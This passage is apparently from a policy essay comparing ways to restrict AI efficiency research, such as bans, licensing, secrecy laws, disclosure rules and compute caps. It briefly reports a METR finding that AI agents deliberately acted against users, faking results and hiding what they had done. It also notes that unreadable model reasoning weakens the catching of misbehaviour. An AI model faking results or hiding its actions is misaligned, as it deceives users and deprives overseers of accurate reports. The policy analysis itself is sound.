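Much of the information outsiders lack is unrelated to algorithms. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared papers by five leading AI companies and six American universities up to March 2025. Only 4% of the companies' papers and 6% of the universities' dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. Companies hold records that would help outsiders study these problems, including logs of how people use the models and reports of safety incidents. A government could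 require companies to share these records, with protection for users' privacy, and still forbid them to publish efficient training methods.

Some outside access has improved since then. For a report in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which AI agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents faked results or hid what they had done. But this access was voluntary, and a company that disliked the findings could refuse next time.

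The leading companies already keep many of their methods secret, so a ban on publishing efficiency research would only slightly reduce scrutiny of them. It would do more to reduce scrutiny of universities and developers such as DeepSeek, which publish methods that other researchers can test. A ban might also give companies a new excuse for refusing to report their training compute or admit investigators, because they could say that doing so might reveal Restricted Research. To prevent this, a law would have to state clearly that the restriction didn't cover incident reports, test results or total compute.

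Under the MIRI draft, official inspectors would see some things METR's investigators did not, including the code for a large training run before it began. But they would report to the coalition rather than the public. To protect trade secrets, Scher suggests that AI systems could review a company's code and tell human inspectors only about possible violations. If the AI reviewer made a mistake, the inspectors might not notice, and outsiders would have no way to check. Clipper had also passed an expert review, and its flaw became public because someone outside that review could test the system and publish what he found.

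## How different forms of restriction compare

A government worried about efficiency research could ban it, license it, keep its results secret, slow it down while requiring companies to publish, or leave it unrestricted and limit only compute. The four side effects would differ a lot between these options.

Nobody has tried any of these designs on AI research, so every rating in the table is an inference. The last column lists the closest case with evidence, usually from another field.

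| Design | Secret state research | Concentration of know-how | Safety research | Open scrutiny | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verified ban that also binds states | Little in total, but a large share of what remains | Stays near its starting level | Mostly legal, with some delays and no stronger models | Weaker for methods; inspectors see more than the public | Soviet biological weapons program |
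| Licensed research under monitoring | Low while companies keep supplying the state | Rises each year | Slower for people without a licence | Depends on what inspectors may publish | American rules on dangerous germs |
| Secrecy rules | High | High | Continues, but outsiders can't use the results | Weakest | Wartime secrecy orders on patents |
| Slower research with required disclosure | Low in declared projects, but hidden ones can copy methods | Low | Gains from wider access | Strongest | METR's partial access to AI companies |
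| Compute cap with research left free | Low at first | Similar to today | Little affected | Similar to today | Current AI research |

### A ban that also binds states

The MIRI draft, the most detailed proposal for a verified ban, would bind state laboratories as well as companies. A national ban that exempted defence would make the state the only legal employer of efficiency researchers. The two kinds of ban could therefore have opposite effects on state secrecy, even if they treated universities identically.

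The order in which the rules take effect also matters. Scher and colleagues describe phasing in their agreement. If private research had to stop before inspectors could enter military data centres, military research could continue in the interim, as it would under a defence exemption, and researchers whom the military hired then might never return to civilian work.

In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025), who favour a worldwide halt, compare its risks with those of three other futures. They rate the halt low-risk for loss of control over AI, misuse and war, but medium-risk for "bad lock-in", such as a lasting authoritarian regime. They also rate the risk of lock-in as medium in a world with as little regulation as today's, and as high under a national project in which the US government races to develop advanced AI.

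### Licensed research under monitoring

Under a licensing system, companies could keep supplying the military with better models, so governments would have less reason to set up secret laboratories. The main drawback is that licence holders would build a growing lead in know-how. The size of that lead would depend partly on how officials grant licences.

Mark and Scher expect American courts to treat a licence for AI development as an administrative prior restraint, meaning a requirement to get official permission before speaking. A law that imposes one generally needs clear standards, prompt decisions and a right of appeal to a judge, and the government has to justify any refusal. These safeguards would help small laboratories most, since they are least able to withstand a long wait. But the safeguards would be hard to combine with a power like the one in Article VIII to redraw the boundaries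 of Restricted Research as conditions change.

Officials would also have to choose what to measure. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that publishes forecasts and policy plans for advanced AI, compares several ways to regulate American developers in *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026). Its ideal is a limit on the risk each company creates, as estimated by outside assessors, because a company could then advance by making its work safer. But it warns that a hostile government could use these subjective estimates to punish a company it disliked. A rule about how companies divide their compute would apply to all of them equally.

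A regulator could restrict efficiency research by prohibiting methods that save more than a fixed amount of training compute, or by judging each method by what it might lead to. A fixed threshold would be harder to abuse, but researchers could get around it by dividing a large saving into several small ones.

### Secrecy rules

Secrecy rules let research continue but stop people from publishing it. The strictest American example is the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about building atomic weapons and producing the material for them was secret unless the government released it. Officials have to classify most other secrets one by one, but nuclear information is "born secret", meaning the law covers it from the moment it exists, even if a private citizen worked it out alone.

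In 2001, the Department of Energy applied this rule to a laser method for enriching uranium that the Australian company Silex had developed privately. A more efficient enrichment method could allow a smaller plant that is easier to hide. Supporters of restricting AI efficiency research make a similar argument about training methods and chips.

Mark and Scher found only one case in which a court directly considered the born-secret rule. In 1979, a federal judge stopped a magazine called The Progressive from printing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. A newspaper then published a letter on the subject, and the government dropped the case. The Supreme Court has never ruled on the question.

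A second law, the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, made the wartime system of secret patents permanent. In peacetime, a secrecy order lasts up to a year, and the government can renew it. In recent years, more than 5,000 orders have been in force at a time. But the Patent Office can withhold only what someone tries to patent, so the law would not stop a researcher from posting a new training method online.

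Mark and Scher (2025) consider classifying AI research on the model of the Atomic Energy Act. But courts presume that bans on publication are unconstitutional unless the government can show that publishing would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage. That would be hard to prove about a method that makes training cheaper.

A classification law would worsen all four side effects more than the other designs would. Officials would decide who got access to secret methods, and they would probably favour state laboratories and companies that already had security clearance. The wartime patent orders are evidence that forced secrecy drives small inventors out of a field, but the effect on AI safety research is an inference. For example, a student who worked out a faster attention algorithm at home might commit a crime by showing it to her supervisor.

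Outsiders would also find it hard to check how the government used the law. Mark and Scher explain that officials often deal with leaks through internal discipline, because a public trial could reveal more secrets.

Secrecy would do little to slow the companies and laboratories that had access to the methods, so it doesn't suit a government that fears what its own companies might build. It suits one that mainly wants to keep the methods from rivals and terrorists, and Mark and Scher discuss both of these aims.

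### Slower research with required disclosure

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed something close to the reverse in *AI 2040*, which describes a future in which American and Chinese action delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls this Plan A and presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher and one of the plan's six authors, says in Axios' *First look* that companies should be open about "everything but the model weights".

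Plan A would slow algorithmic research and make companies disclose it. The United States and China would limit how fast companies improved their algorithms and could ban particular algorithms or lines of research. In the scenario, regulators try to get most progress from larger training runs and steer companies toward improvements that are hard to copy, such as large collections of training tasks.

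The disclosure rule, which the group calls total research transparency, covers nearly all algorithms, code and documentation from frontier projects. The public would also see experiments and training runs almost immediately. *AI 2040 transparency plan* explains how this could work without releasing the models themselves. Companies would train models and run experiments in special data centres that both governments monitored. One database there, which no human could read directly, would hold the weights, some training data and settings, and the numbers a model computes as it runs. A second database would hold everything else, and anyone could request information from it.

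Information could leave the data centre at only about one megabyte a second, and a copy of everything that left would go into a free public archive. A one-megabyte research paper would take a second to get out. The weights of a model with a trillion parameters, at 16 bits each, would take 23 days, even if a thief could use the whole connection. The limit protects weights far better than algorithms, as its designers intend, but 23 days is short enough that the weights would need other defences too.

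Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, which people write and discuss, but not weights, which only instruct a machine. Requiring companies to keep weights secret and publish their algorithms would therefore raise fewer free-speech problems than classifying the algorithms, although companies might sue for compensation for their lost trade secrets.

Members of the public could buy compute in the same data centres and run experiments on unfinished frontier models. This would give outside safety researchers much better access than they have now. Know-how would also be less concentrated, because every company could read its rivals' methods.

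The AI Futures Project expects openness to also slow research by reducing the reward for it. Its example is a new kind of model that would reason in numbers people can't read instead of in text. Many researchers think readable reasoning helps them catch misbehaviour, but each company has a motive to give it up before its rivals do. If everyone could copy the new design immediately, the company that developed it would lose that safeguard and gain little.

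The argument is plausible for expensive work at leading companies. It is weaker for efficiency research in general, because academics publish methods to build their reputations, and DeepSeek has kept developing new methods even though it publishes many of them. Openness alone probably wouldn't slow these researchers much, so Plan A also depends on the direct limits.

Hidden projects could also copy whatever companies published. The group estimates that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak under total research transparency. It compares this with two more secretive designs:

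- If researchers worked inside a secure boundary and auditors released redacted reports, about 47% would leak, mostly because people would remember what they had seen when they went home.
- If researchers lived on the site and could neither leave nor send messages out, about 14% would leak.

The group calls these figures very rough and says its members are not security experts. Still, the figures suggest that slowing research matters more than hiding it. If efficiency tripled each year and a hidden project got 47% of the progress, measured on a logarithmic scale, its methods would improve by about 68% a year from leaks alone. If regulation slowed the yearly gain to 41% and the project got 67% of the progress on the same scale, its methods would improve by only about 26% a year.

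Some direct evidence suggests that limits on disclosure weaken scrutiny. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice*, by an evaluator at METR, describes the work behind METR's May 2026 report on four AI companies. METR had to show how each of its questions related to the risk of misaligned AI, so it couldn't just ask a company to describe its training process in detail. For months, only a small group at METR could discuss all the answers. When the group was allowed to talk to more people, those people raised many considerations that were new to the group. This is a first-hand account of how redaction hindered the work, though the evaluator has a professional interest in better access.

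The same evaluator doubts that governments will go as far as Plan A, because they would have to destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and the United States would give up much of its lead over China. A weaker system that relies on outside auditors is more likely. The AI Futures Project also expects opposition from leading companies, and it admits that these companies might avoid safety research that could embarrass them if they had to publish the results.

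A more basic objection from supporters of a ban would be that regulators under Plan A can stop research they see coming, but can't withdraw a surprising result that is already public. If someone published a method that needed only a few chips, hidden projects would learn about it as soon as regulators did. People might even be able to use it to improve open-weight models they had already downloaded.

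### A compute cap with research left free

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act comes close to this last design, since its sponsors' outline has a compute threshold but no rule on efficiency research. Carlsmith would also rely mainly on compute limits for the first few years. Under this design, interpretability researchers could build new kinds of model without approval, and universities could keep publishing training methods. States would have less reason to take over research that companies could legally do for them, though some military work would remain secret.

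Supporters of a ban would object that the cap would stop working once the limit on unmonitored chips fell low enough to cover home computers, which would take about three years if efficiency tripled annually. Leaving research unrestricted could therefore require less surveillance than a ban at first, but more later.

How long the cap stayed effective would depend partly on whether it limited each training run or all the compute a company used for research. By MIRI's figures, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would take a single H100 about 32 years. A per-run cap would therefore allow a company with 100,000 H100s to complete about 3,100 such runs a year to test more efficient methods.

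A limit on total research compute would slow efficiency research without making any idea illegal. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A*, a list of suggestions for further research, estimates that cutting research compute to a tenth would make an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, about six times slower (80% confidence interval 3.5 to 8). If the same ratio applied to today's research, a threefold yearly gain in efficiency would fall to a gain of about 20% a year. This comparison is loose because AI systems would do much more of the research in an intelligence explosion than they do now.

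*How to pace the US frontier* includes a strict version of such a limit. During a temporary pause, companies would have to use all their compute to run existing models for customers. The AI Futures Project accepts that people would still find ways to make those models cheaper to run. A later stage might reserve 70% of compute for customers and 25% for safety research, which would leave 5% for work on capabilities.

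Barnett's study of past innovations suggests that researchers using small clusters would still discover some new algorithms even under a ban on all research that needs a lot of compute. *AI 2040 transparency plan* assumes instead that nobody would discover any.

### Remedies and their trade-offs

Governments could add safeguards to any of these designs. A broad exemption for safety research would spare researchers most of the delays, but it would also let some capability work pass as safety research, because many projects serve both purposes. The AI Futures Project's proposal for safety compute is meant to avoid this problem by requiring companies to publish the code and results of the research they do with it, apart from approved exceptions. A company could still use the compute to improve its models' capabilities, but its rivals would share the benefit without paying for the research.

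This condition also has a drawback for safety research. Companies might keep their best production code out of the experiments to prevent copying, and the findings might then not apply to the models they sell. The AI Futures Project would therefore start with about 5% of compute and let auditors approve some redactions. The condition also conflicts with a ban on efficiency research, because it would make public the methods the ban was meant to hold back.

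Delayed publication is a compromise between secrecy and openness. If companies reported new methods to officials immediately and published them a year later, officials would have a year to lower the compute cap. But the delay wouldn't slow the research. Hidden groups that relied on published methods would make the same progress a year later, so the limit on unmonitored chips would reach home computers after about four years instead of three. The companies would also stay a year ahead of outsiders, which would concentrate know-how further. Mistakes like the one DeepMind found in OpenAI's training rule would take longer to correct.

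Shared research facilities would reduce that concentration. A university group could learn to train large models on a public cluster without paying for its own auditors and secure building. But whoever ran the cluster would decide which projects got time on it. A government could also turn one national facility into a classified laboratory more easily than it could take over fifty separate ones.

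Inspection is the most direct remedy for secret state programs, but inspectors learn the methods they see. *AI 2040 transparency plan* warns that people who regularly went in and out of a secure AI data centre would almost certainly report most of its algorithms to their governments. Under the MIRI draft, American and Chinese inspectors would have the most access. Inspection could therefore spread methods between the two leading AI powers while other countries learned little.

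Whistleblower protection would help where inspectors can't go. The AI Futures Project thinks that interviews and legal protection might be enough to check how private companies use their compute, if the penalties for cheating were harsh. These measures would do less to inform the public about a classified program. American intelligence employees can legally report wrongdoing to inspectors general and congressional committees, but they can't give classified information to journalists. Managers of a secret program might also respond by telling each employee less, so fewer people could notice a dangerous mistake.

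An expiry date would make a restriction less likely to become permanent and keep protecting established companies, but it would not guarantee an end. When Congress passed the Patriot Act in 2001, it set expiry dates for 16 of the new surveillance powers. In 2006 it made 14 permanent, and the other two lapsed only in 2020. A known date would also give states a reason to develop better methods in secret and use them as soon as the restriction ended. Governments could avoid this by making the end depend on progress in safety research, but officials who wanted to keep the restriction could then say that there hadn't been enough progress.
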